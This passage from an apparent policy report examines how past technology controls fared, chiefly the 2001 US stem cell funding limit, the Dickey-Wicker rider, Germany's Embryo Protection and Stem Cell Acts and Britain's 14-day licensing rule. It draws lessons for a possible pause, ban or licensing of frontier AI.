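| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly successful |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less over time | Yes | Mostly successful, under private bodies |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Controls collapsed |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No, as of 1975 | No | Yes | Early success, later disagreement |

Comparing AI with another technology is misleading when AI lacks the feature that made control of that technology succeed or fail. American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but encryption is software and knowledge, and determined users got it anyway. American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and products that kept a weak "export-grade" option had security holes for years afterwards. A trained AI model resembles encryption because it is a file, while the specialised chips that train it are more like uranium. Vermeer therefore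 warns against rules that depend on stopping the spread of software or models, and adds that control of hardware may fail too if dangerous systems can eventually be trained on ordinary computers. Uranium controls don't face this problem, because the amount of uranium a bomb needs does not keep falling.

In genetic engineering, scientists found it easier to agree on restrictions when the concern was technical than when it was ethical. The pause on recombinant DNA worked because a small group of scientists shared a technical worry about safety. When scientists later proposed a moratorium on editing human embryos that would become children, the proposal raised ethical questions and many leading researchers refused to support it. Vermeer treats reproductive cloning as a failure of international governance because countries could not agree on its ethics. Max Tegmark considers the same case a triumph,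 but he is judging by the number of clones while Vermeer is judging the negotiations, so both can be right.

Nuclear control still needed agreement. Images of Hiroshima and later bomb tests made people fear nuclear weapons, and Vermeer doubts AI will ever cause as much fear. He thinks a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, though he allows that a serious incident could change this. Many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause ignored it themselves. Governments that limited chips would have to persuade one another that the danger was real, but they would not need the public to despise AI researchers.

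### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, and most of them have a historical record to check.

- What did the 2001 funding limit do? Either the work that American scientists gave up was done elsewhere or with other money, or some of it was never done.
- Which laws lasted? Miller's theory implies that bans on things nearly everybody condemns will outlast limits that divide the public. Barnett's implies that laws will give way wherever a technology offers large and quick rewards.
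- Why has nobody cloned a child, as far as anyone knows? Disgust would support Tegmark's hopes for AI, and the more practical explanations would support them much less.
- Where did banned work go? A few clinics in permissive countries would matter less than a research field that had moved intact.
- Is opposition to AI moral opposition of the same kind? People who object because they may lose their jobs might accept compensation. People who think that building the technology is wrong in itself probably would not.
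- Is compute easier to control than eggs, embryos or knowledge? The nuclear precedent applies only while the chips stay scarce and traceable, and while training a dangerous system still takes a great many of them.

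## What the 2001 funding limit did to American stem cell research

The 2001 funding limit is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of these controversies. It applied in one country, began on a known date and covered one kind of cell, so researchers can compare American work on those cells with similar work it didn't restrict. Several teams have done so, and most found that American scientists lost ground in the first few years. They disagree about how much research the limit prevented and whether the effect lasted.

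### What the rule allowed

On 9 August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. NIH's *Criteria for Federal Funding of Research on Existing Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (2001) set the cut-off at nine o'clock that evening. Work on deriving the line had to have begun by then, with the removal of the inner cells from the embryo. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and its donors must have given informed consent without any financial inducement. NIH kept a registry of eligible lines, and every grant application had to name a line on it.

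The cut-off date came from the argument about complicity. Bush (2001), in *The President's Radio Address*, described the existing lines as ones "where the life and death decision has already been made", so paying for research on them would not encourage anyone to destroy another embryo. He counted more than 60 such lines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, the registry at first listed 78, but many were unavailable or unsuitable, and scientists ended up with 21. These lines, made with 1990s methods, were harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer ones.

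Whether this was a restriction depends on what we compare it with. The federal government had never paid for research on these cells, so in one sense the rule was generous. But in August 2000 the Clinton administration had published guidelines that would have allowed federal funding for work on lines from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, with no cut-off date, as long as non-federal money paid for deriving them. Scientists had already begun applying for grants when the new administration put off the first review meeting in April 2001. They lost money they had expected but never received.

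Scientists who studied newer lines with other money had to keep that money separate from their federal grants, but they may not have needed the separate laboratories that many of them set up. In *US stem cell rules clarified*, Brickley (2002) reported that simple bookkeeping was enough under a March 2002 NIH notice. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless describes research groups that built duplicate laboratories, perhaps because their universities wanted a wide margin of safety.

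### How much research went missing

In 1998, the year James Thomson reported the first human embryonic stem cell lines, American researchers also published a breakthrough in RNA interference, a process scientists can use to switch off chosen genes. Both discoveries opened popular new fields, but RNA interference research faced no similar funding limit. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, therefore used it as a guide to how embryonic stem cell research would have developed without the limit. For each year up to 2007, they counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited 16 core papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, since scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it.

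An example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. Suppose that before 2001 the core stem cell papers get 100 American citations and 100 foreign ones a year, and the core RNA interference papers get 200 of each. A few years later the RNA interference papers get 400 American citations and 500 foreign ones, so the American count is 80 percent of the foreign count. The stem cell papers now get 250 foreign citations. If American stem cell research had kept pace in the same way, they would also get 200 American citations, which is 80 percent of 250. They get 120, a shortfall of 40 percent.

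In this example American citations rose from 100 to 120, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the rule did no harm. Comparing 120 directly with 250 would overstate the harm by counting the general spread of science to other countries as an effect of the rule.

Furman and colleagues estimated that American stem cell research fell an average of 35 to 40 percent short of its expected level after the 2001 funding limit. The shortfall was 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002–03 and 29 percent in 2004–07. By 2007 it had narrowed to about 21 percent, a gap that could have been due to chance.

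The funding limit doesn't easily explain the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so scientists had finished most of that year's papers before August. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, but that leaves only a few months for the effect to appear. They also found a gap of about 36 percent in 1999, when nobody knew who the next president would be. It shrank to 11 percent in 2000, and the numbers were small in both years. Some of the measured effect may be noise, or a lag that began before the rule.

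Another difficulty is that the method exaggerates the American loss if the rule drew foreign scientists into the field. Suppose that 30 of the 250 foreign citations in the example came from scientists who entered only because the rule had held the Americans back. Without the rule there would have been 220 foreign citations and 176 American ones, so the true shortfall would be 32 percent instead of 40. Nobody can tell from these figures whether this happened. Setting the American shortfall aside, embryonic stem cell research ran 7 percent ahead of RNA interference in 2002–03, but the margin of error runs from about 40 percent below RNA interference to twice its level.

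The size of the shortfall also depends on the choice of comparison field. Furman and colleagues tried two others: articles that appeared next to the core stem cell papers in the same journals, and stem cell research that used adult or animal cells. The American shortfall was as follows.

| Comparison field | 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring journal articles | 37% | 46% | 23% |
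| Other stem cell research | 28% (could be chance) | 36% | None |

Furman and colleagues distrust the last comparison because laboratories could easily switch from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. But switching would have increased American work on other stem cells and made the embryonic shortfall look larger, whereas it looks smaller. It seems more likely that American stem cell research was losing ground for reasons unrelated to the rule, or that the rule also discouraged work on other kinds of stem cell.

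### Why other counts found no loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers instead of citations. Americans had a 34 percent share of the 1,847 papers they found on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, compared with 29 percent for other stem cell research over the same years and 34 percent for RNA interference. They concluded that the limit had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, though they found a brief lag in the early 2000s.

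The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the five years after Thomson's breakthrough, about 2 percent of their total for 1999 to 2010. Even if Americans had published none of those papers, their share for the whole period would have barely changed. The total mostly measures what happened after the recovery, while the largest shortfalls in the citation study came before it.

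They also counted different things. American scientists had published 442 papers citing the core stem cell papers by the end of 2001, while Vakili and colleagues found 42 papers worldwide over a longer period. Many of the citing authors must have been writing reviews or doing related work without using human embryonic stem cells. If so, the citation study measured interest in the field as well as experiments, and interest may have fallen faster than experimental work.

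Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, tried to count only experimental papers, checking them by hand and excluding reviews, commentaries and work on materials derived from the cells. American groups produced 185 of 449 papers in 2002–06 and 714 of 1,716 in 2007–11, or about 41 percent in both periods. In 2003, the worst year by the citation measure, they produced 14 of 31. Löser and colleagues also argue that RNA interference is a poor comparison because it requires only ordinary molecular biology skills, while embryonic stem cell research requires scarce material and specially trained people.

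That objection is reasonable, but a steady share does not show that the limit did no harm, because the share might otherwise have been higher. Löser and colleagues give some evidence that it could have been. In research on reprogrammed cells, which governments hardly regulated, American groups published 67 percent of papers in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011. Both figures are well above 41 percent, although some Americans may have taken up reprogrammed cells because embryonic ones were harder to fund.

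The early loss was probably real, since it appears in the citation study whichever of the three comparison fields is used, but it was small in absolute terms. If the 60 percent shortfall that Furman and colleagues estimated for 2003 applied to experiments, Americans would have published about 35 papers that year without the limit, instead of 14.

### How American scientists made up the ground

Wealthy universities recovered first. Furman and colleagues found an average shortfall of about 33 percent at the top 25 American universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The top universities nearly closed the gap after 2003, but the others had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. It kept its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from anything federal money paid for. Scientists who depended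 on federal grants at universities that could not raise such sums bore more of the loss.

International partnerships also helped by letting American scientists take part in work on newer lines without moving abroad. Papers by American authors alone fell sharply, while papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. Vakili and colleagues found that American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the comparison fields.

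This mattered most for deriving new lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. The American share of research on deriving lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–05, then rose to 27.3 percent in 2006–08. Meanwhile the American share grew in research on turning the cells into particular tissues and in research on medical uses. Of the 37 American papers on deriving lines, 26 had foreign co-authors.

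The percentages make the fall sound larger than it was. Americans published five papers on deriving stem cell lines in 2002–05, and would have published about 11 if their share of these papers had matched their share of the whole field. Vakili and colleagues pointed out that such papers made up less than a tenth of the total, so even a large fall in their number would hardly affect overall output.

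Moon and Cho describe deriving new lines as the activity the rule hit directly, but the Dickey-Wicker Amendment already barred federal funding for it. The rule instead reduced demand, because laboratories that depended on federal grants had little use for new lines, which gave others less reason to make them. This fits the Catholic bishops' argument about demand and suggests that Bush's rule did some of what he wanted, at least in the United States. China's and Britain's shares of this work each rose by nearly 17 percentage points in 2002–05, though that is only about six papers each. No study has counted how many embryos scientists destroyed, the number that mattered most to the rule's supporters.

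### What California's money bought

In 2004, California's voters passed Proposition 71, a ballot initiative to raise $3 billion for stem cell research through state bonds. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because California also paid for other kinds of stem cell research, but the state had clearly promised far more than its scientists could have expected from Washington.

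State money came too late to explain the start of the recovery. American output began to rebound in 2004, but New Jersey, the first state to distribute research grants, did not do so until December 2005, and by 2007 laboratories had received only a small part of the money that states had approved. Private donors and foreign partners better explain the early rebound. State money mattered more later. Vakili and colleagues found that until about 2007, output followed similar paths in states that funded the research early and states that never did. After that, it rose in the first group and fell in the second.

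*The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, by Staudt and a co-author, estimates the effect of California's programme with the synthetic control method, which compares California with a mixture of other states weighted to resemble it before the programme began. After 2004 California produced 20 percent more stem cell papers than this mixture. The average quality of its papers hardly changed.

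The 20 percent gain is California's, and the national gain may have been smaller. If researchers or projects moved to California from other states, as Carl Gulbrandsen's warning implied they might, this would raise California's count and lower the comparison state's. The decline in states that did not fund the work is consistent with such moves, but it may have had other causes.

Proposition 71 was also meant to free scientists from the old lines, but, surprisingly, many kept using them. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues, 2013) examined 185 embryonic stem cell studies from 2008 to 2011 that California had helped to fund. Of these, 171 used at least one line that Bush had approved, and 143 used only approved lines. Federal grants might have tied some of the scientists to the old lines, but 63 of the 75 studies without federal money also used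 an approved line.

Schuldt and colleagues attribute this to a head start. A line that many laboratories have already studied comes with published results and practical know-how, so the next laboratory is more likely to choose it. They simulated a field in which scientists pick lines in proportion to past use and no policy influences them, and the simulation closely matched the real pattern. One of the 21 approved lines, H9 from Wisconsin, appeared in 996 of the 2,338 studies they examined worldwide. Scientists in countries with quite different laws favoured the same few lines. The ban on federal money for newer lines therefore seems to have hindered ordinary laboratory research less than many scientists claimed at the time. It may have hindered the development of treatments more, because mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines.

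### What happened to companies and patients

Published papers are a poor measure of what patients received. Simcha Jong and Hsini Huang looked instead at companies developing cell therapies, treatments that put living cells into a patient. The 2001 funding limit did not apply to private money, so companies could continue as before.

Huang and Jong's *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (2014) found that American companies moved 26 new cell therapies into testing in 2002 and only 10 in 2005, while the number from foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. American companies were ahead again by 2006. Their *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (2019), which used a sample of 570 projects, again found that American firms started fewer projects and abandoned more of them when public funding became uncertain, and that the pattern reversed as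 the outlook improved. In Universiteit Leiden's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019), Jong explains that companies prefer to invest where the prospects for public research funding are good. New treatments also need equipment makers, investors and trial partners, and each may hesitate if the others do.

If this is right, the limit reached well beyond embryonic cells, because most cell therapies do not use them. That would also help explain why the American shortfall looked smaller when measured against other stem cell research, which the rule would also have discouraged. But the timing fits poorly, because the lowest point came four years after the rule and a year after California had voted to spend $3 billion. The evidence on failures is also thin. Companies eventually abandoned 48 of the 52 American projects that began in 2001–03 (92 percent) and 23 of the 27 foreign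 ones (85 percent), so only four survived in each group. Jong acknowledges that drawing general conclusions from a single case is always difficult.

Nobody has shown that foreign companies took up the therapies that American ones dropped, although the foreign gain of 19 projects is close to the American loss of 16. The foreign companies may have been developing different treatments for different diseases, and the number of foreign projects might have risen anyway.

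No one can count the scientists who never entered the field or the treatments they might have helped develop, and these studies leave them out. In April 2004, more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Bush that funding restrictions were making it hard to attract new scientists.

Most of the early loss of papers looks permanent for the United States because American scientists never made up the gap. By 2007 their annual output had recovered towards the expected level but had not passed it, and figures from Löser and colleagues show no surge through 2011, two years after President Obama ended the limit.

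### Countries that restricted the research itself

The American rule was mild by international standards. Vakili and colleagues sorted other countries by whether their laws or prevailing norms constrained embryonic stem cell research. The ten restrictive countries included Germany, France, Italy and Japan, and the 34 permissive ones included Britain, Israel, China and South Korea. Most of the restrictive countries banned the research but allowed work on other stem cells. Each group's share of the world's papers from about 1999 to 2010 was as follows.

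| | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Over the whole period, the restrictive countries had less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers that their other stem cell research would predict. Germany had 4 percent of the embryonic papers and 8 percent of the others, while Japan had 4 and 9 percent. Israel and Singapore each had 4 percent of the embryonic papers but 1 percent of the others. Permissive rules were not enough by themselves, since China had 6 percent of the embryonic papers and 9 percent or more of the others.

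This is stronger evidence than anything in the American record that restrictions can reduce research. But countries chose their own laws, and scientists in a country that disapproves of embryo research may be less keen to do it whatever the law says. Vakili and colleagues also gave each country one label for the whole period, including those that relaxed their rules.

A rise in the permissive countries' share also doesn't show that work moved there from the restrictive countries. If German scientists had given up embryonic research and nobody had replaced them, every other country's share would still have risen, because shares must add up to 100 percent. Some work probably did move. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them an opening. But how much moved is unknown.

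### When private money pays for the field

Companies pay for most frontier AI themselves, so withholding government grants would mostly affect university researchers. The stem cell record suggests that the poorest universities would lose most. That might leave even more of the research to companies, which people who distrust those companies would not welcome.

Huang and Jong's results suggest that such a rule could still affect companies if investors take government support as a sign of a field's prospects, because official disapproval might then deter them. But cell therapy firms relied heavily on universities for new ideas. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that university science affects research at established firms only when it reaches them as inventions or as scientists with PhDs. Cutting public money for AI would therefore slow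 the leading companies mainly by reducing the supply of trained people, which would take years.

The laws of the restrictive countries are a closer model for an AI ban, because a law against the research itself applies no matter who pays for it. Judging by those countries, a national ban on frontier AI could greatly reduce the banned work within that country, but it might not do much to the field as a whole. The United States and the permissive countries together produced almost nine tenths of the embryonic stem cell papers, and a ban on frontier AI that left out the leading countries would have the same weakness.

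Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work hardest to get around a limit when they find the field exciting, can get other money and disagree with the reason for the limit. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions even more clearly than stem cell research did. The third is less certain, since some AI researchers share the fears behind the 2023 call for a pause, whereas most stem cell scientists seem to have rejected the reasons for Bush's rule. But even researchers who agree with a limit may not follow it if their competitors carry on, as happened after the 2023 call.

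## Which legal limits lasted

President Bush's limit on stem cell funding lasted seven years and seven months. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which withholds federal money from research that destroys embryos, expires every year, but Congress has kept renewing it for thirty years. A rule's official term is a poor guide to how long it will last. Germany and Britain put their limits into permanent law, Germany as a criminal ban and Britain as a licensing system, and both have had to decide what to do about new science that the original text did not cover.

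### A ban that expires every year

In 1994 a panel advising NIH recommended federal funding for research on human embryos, including some created for the purpose. President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos. Congress went further with a condition on NIH's budget, named after Republican representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, which became law in January 1996. *Human Embryo Research* (Stith-Coleman, 1998) summarises the 1998 version, which barred money for creating embryos for research and for studies in which an embryo is "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly exposed to risk of injury or death" beyond what the rules allow for a fetus in the womb. That version defined embryos to include clones.

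In June 1996, a House committee voted to continue the ban. John Eppig of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine told The Scientist's *Notebook* that nobody would win votes by promising to remove it, because the research's possible benefits for cancer or immunology were so hard to explain to the public.

Yearly renewal helps the rider last because of how Congress passes budgets. The rider is a few lines in a $1.7 trillion bill that also pays for schools, job training and Medicaid, so a member who wants to remove it has to make it an issue in negotiations over the whole bill. If those negotiations fail, Congress usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending under the same conditions, including the rider.

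The House and Senate committees both kept Dickey-Wicker in their drafts of the 2026 budget, even though they started about $24 billion apart. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), from the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, records this with approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026), funding lapsed twice before the president signed the bill in February, and the House approved it by only 217 votes to 214. In *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider*, Rep. Bobby Scott's office celebrates the removal of dozens of new riders that Republicans had tried to attach to the same package. New riders need enough support to be added, while existing ones stay in the bill unless enough members agree to remove them.

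The wording left a large gap. In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised that stem cells are not embryos, since they cannot develop into a human being. Federal money could therefore fund work on the cells as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryo. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all relied on this reading, though they disagreed about which cells qualified for funding.

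Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, challenged this reading of the law in court in 2009. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* they argued that Obama's policy forced them to compete for grants with research that Congress had forbidden. Much of the case depended on whether "research" on embryonic cells includes the step that produced them. If it does, the research destroys an embryo, whoever paid for that step. Judge Royce Lamberth accepted that it does in August 2010 and froze the funding. NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments. An appeals court suspended the freeze after 17 days.

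In April 2011 the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority thought the present tense of "are destroyed" probably did not cover embryos destroyed years earlier. Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research* reports two further reasons. A freeze would have caused substantial hardship for scientists in the middle of long projects, and Congress had renewed the rider every year knowing that NIH was funding work on the cells. Lamberth then dismissed the case, saying he had to follow the higher court. Another panel upheld the dismissal in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

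Each year that opponents of the research kept the rider, they also strengthened the argument that Congress, by renewing it, had accepted the government's narrow reading. They could have asked Congress to add the cells to the text, but that would have reopened a settlement that was otherwise safe.

The rider also left private and state money alone, because it applied only to federal funds. But a spending rider can stop private work that needs a federal permit. Since late 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, the research arm of an anti-abortion organisation, describes this as filling a gap left by Dickey-Wicker. No company can legally run such a trial without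 the FDA's review, so this rider works as a national ban. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the budget measure for 2027 also has a provision on human embryo research.

The AI counterpart of Dickey-Wicker would be a clause forbidding agencies to pay for frontier models. It would barely affect companies that use their own money. A clause like the FDA one would matter much more, but only if AI companies needed a federal permit.

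### Rules that change with the president

Bush set the 2001 limit by presidential decision rather than by statute, so it needed no renewal and the next president could revoke it. Congress could not easily end it while Bush was in office. In January 2007 the House passed a bill to fund work on embryonic stem cells regardless of when they were derived, with 211 co-sponsors according to the Congressional Research Service. Bush vetoed that year's version, as he had vetoed a similar bill in 2006. Obama revoked the limit on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office.

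Obama's order gave the health secretary, acting through NIH, authority to support responsible research on embryonic stem cells, but it did not require NIH to approve new lines. NIH cites the order as background to its January 2026 pause. The agency could thus reverse part of its 2009 practice without revoking anything. In the notice, NIH asks scientists where the approved lines are sufficient, where they need new ones, what work requires embryonic cells, and what other models should get more funding. More than 200 of the 503 approved lines carry mutations linked to diseases.

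The replies split much as they had in earlier debates. ISSCR, the international stem cell society, wrote that the alternatives to embryonic cells still depend on them, because scientists use embryonic cells as the benchmark for checking reprogrammed ones. It added that nearly half of the world's clinical trials of products made from embryonic cells were in the United States in late 2024. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) reports that a federation of biological societies also asked NIH to lift the pause.

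The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Public Comment* (2026) asked NIH to end all funding for embryonic stem cell research. One reason it gives is the alternative of reprogrammed cells, which Yamanaka developed partly to avoid destroying more embryos. It also argues that patients might refuse treatments made from embryos, just as some Americans hesitated to take covid vaccines because of the vaccines' links to cell lines from abortions. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had told senators that the products of science should be "ethically acceptable to everybody". Taken literally, that standard would let any sizeable group of objectors veto public research, even research that most people support. But a weaker version is reasonable. If two methods work equally well and one offends many taxpayers, a public agency has a good reason to fund the other. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether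 reprogrammed cells work as well as embryonic ones, a scientific question on which the two sides also disagree.

Comments closed on 24 April 2026. NIH does not seem to have announced a decision by late November, when the pause that Bhattacharya called temporary had lasted ten months.

Policy on fetal tissue has changed even more often. In June 2019 the first Trump administration stopped government scientists from using tissue from elective abortions and sent outside grant applications to an ethics board, which in 2020 advised against funding 13 of the 14 it considered. The Biden administration lifted these limits in April 2021. In January 2026 NIH ended its support for research using this tissue, both in its own laboratories and outside them. The Department of War followed on 20 October. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article for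 the anti-abortion outlet LifeNews, quotes the department's memorandum, which covers animal experiments as well as studies of people and expires in October 2028, a few weeks before the next presidential election.

A rule may still have lasting effects after a later administration cancels it. Powers Health's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports that NIH spent $115 million on such research in 2018 and less in later years. NIH says that the research has declined steadily since 2019, with 77 projects in the 2024 fiscal year, and presents the decline as a sign that scientists have found better methods. That may be partly right, because laboratories can now grow small organ-like structures from stem cells. But the first limits also came in 2019, and the research did not recover after 2021. A scientist who has seen the rules change twice has good reason not to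 build a laboratory around fetal tissue, whatever the current policy. Aaron Levine's survey found that stem cell researchers reacted similarly to uncertainty.

A comparable federal rule for AI lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

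### Germany's ban and its moving date

German law on embryos is much stricter. Under the Embryo Protection Act, in force since January 1991, anyone who uses an embryo for a purpose other than preserving it faces up to three years in prison or a fine. The same penalty applies to fertilising an egg for any purpose except starting a pregnancy in the woman it came from. Private donors and state governments cannot get around these bans by funding the work, because the work itself is a crime.

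Germany's Embryo Protection Act was written before anyone had grown human embryonic stem cells, so it did not cover imported ones. In 2000 Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, applied for a grant to work on imported cell lines, and Germans argued about it for much of the next two years. Many thought it hypocritical to forbid the destruction of embryos at home and then use cells from embryos destroyed abroad. Others thought it wrong to withhold possible treatments because of embryos that had already been destroyed.

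Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 was a compromise that generally prohibited importing and using embryonic stem cells, but allowed lines that scientists abroad had made before 1 January 2002 from surplus fertility-clinic embryos. Like Bush's cutoff date, this one had already passed, so that German demand could not cause anyone to destroy another embryo. Each project needed approval from the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, after an ethics committee's review. Applicants had to show that the research was important and that other cells would not do.

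The old stem cell lines aged in Germany as they did in the United States. In 2006 the DFG, the country's main research funder, asked parliament to abolish the cut-off date. In April 2008 the Bundestag, voting without party instructions, rejected both abolition and a complete ban on the research, and moved the date to 1 May 2007 by 346 votes to 228. It also clarified that the law applied only to cells inside Germany, so German scientists no longer had to fear prosecution for working with foreign colleagues on newer lines.

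It is debatable whether this kept the original promise. The new date was also in the past, so the vote could not directly cause the destruction of any embryo. But a laboratory abroad could now expect that German scientists might one day be allowed to use whatever it made next. A cut-off date protects embryos only if people believe it will not move, and each move makes that harder to believe. Parliament could answer that one move in six years, to a date nobody could have anticipated, gave laboratories little incentive to act on that expectation.

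The core of the German law did not change. Deriving a stem cell line from an embryo remained a crime, even though this put German scientists at a disadvantage for decades. In 2021 the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, called for research on surplus embryos to become legal. German politicians have unusually strong reasons to be careful. The constitution begins with human dignity, the constitutional court has held that this protects life before birth, and the memory of Nazi medical experiments has shaped the debate.

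An AI version of Germany's stem cell law would make superintelligence a crime, as the bills that Perrigo describes in the United States and Britain would, but exempt models that existed by a certain date. Developers would then have the same reason as German stem cell scientists to ask every few years for a later date.

### Britain's licences and the fourteen-day limit

Britain allows scientists to do almost any kind of embryo research, but only with a licence. This system originated with a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which the government set up after the first IVF births. Its 1984 report recommended a regulator and a 14-day limit on growing embryos outside the body.

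Warnock's committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak appears at about that time. This groove marks where the body's axis will form, and after it appears an embryo can no longer split into identical twins. People could accept the limit without agreeing that an individual begins at that point. The committee's members had no agreed view of the embryo's moral status, and three of the sixteen opposed all embryo research. But a law needs a line that an inspector can check, and days are easy to count. In their evidence, the British Medical Association had also proposed 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17, when the nervous system starts to develop.

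Scientists accepted the 14-day limit mainly because it did not restrict their work at the time and because they feared a complete ban. Nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in a dish for anything close to two weeks. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, and only a shortage of parliamentary time stopped it. The same year the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the 14-day limit before any law required it. Researchers and patients also founded a campaign group, Progress. When the Commons voted again in April 1990, it supported embryo research by 364 to 193. Five years of research under the limit and better explanations of what the research was for had presumably helped to reassure some members.

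The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991. The HFEA licenses each research project for up to three years. It cannot license anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, and a scientist who does so risks ten years in prison. Parliament has been much more flexible about the purposes of research. The original Act mainly allowed work on infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease, and in 2001 Parliament added serious disease in general, which allowed stem cell research.

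Critics of this system argue that the licence protects the embryo very little. The Charlotte Lozier Institute argues that the "special status" the Warnock report gave the embryo ruled out only frivolous or unnecessary experiments in practice. A scientist with a good enough reason may still destroy as many embryos as the project needs. Someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life will see the British rules as a regulated way of violating that right. The rules were meant to reassure the much larger number of people who felt uneasy about the research and wanted to know that someone was overseeing it, not to satisfy people who hold that belief.

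For 26 years after the vote, the 14-day limit constrained nobody. Then in 2016 Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's team in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou's in New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, and stopped because of the limit. Calls to revise it appeared the same week. Researchers wanted to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when the organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail. They can hardly study this period in any other way. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its list of absolute prohibitions and asked countries to discuss it with their publics. In late 2024 the HFEA supported extending the limit to 28 days.

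The regulator can only advise, however. Changing the 14-day limit takes an Act of Parliament, and a bill on embryos would let members propose tighter rules as well as looser ones. Supporters of 28 days also face a fair objection that if scientists accepted a limit while it did not restrict their work and want to move it as soon as it does, the public may wonder whether the next limit will be any firmer. The best reply is that Warnock's committee chose 14 days to suit the science of 1984, and that openly reconsidering a rule does not mean the public was deceived about it.

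In 2023 several teams, including Jacob Hanna's at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, used stem cells to build structures that resemble an embryo of up to about 14 days, without an egg or sperm. British law did not clearly treat these structures as embryos, so the 14-day limit did not cover them. In 2024 scientists wrote a voluntary code for research on them.

The closest AI equivalent is a licence for training runs, with a fixed ceiling on compute that the regulator has no power to waive.

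### The four forms compared

| Legal form | What it forbids | Who must act | How long it has lasted | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rider: Dickey-Wicker | Federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos | Congress renews it yearly, and stopgap budgets carry it over | Since 1996, with much the same wording | Private and state money; work on existing lines |
| Presidential or agency policy: the 2001 limit and the fetal tissue rules | Federal money for newer lines, or for tissue from elective abortions | Nobody renews it, and a new administration can end it | 2001 to 2009 for stem cells; fetal tissue rules changed in 2019, 2021 and 2026 | Private and state money; foreign laboratories |
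| Criminal ban with an exception: Germany | Destroying embryos for research; using lines made after a set date | Parliament must vote to change it | Since 1991, with the import date moved in 2008 | Older imported lines; work done abroad |
| Licensing: Britain | Unlicensed embryo research; growing embryos past 14 days | The HFEA renews licences, but Parliament must vote to change the limit | Since 1991, with wider purposes from 2001 | Embryo-like structures made from stem cells |

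### Agreement, inertia or low cost

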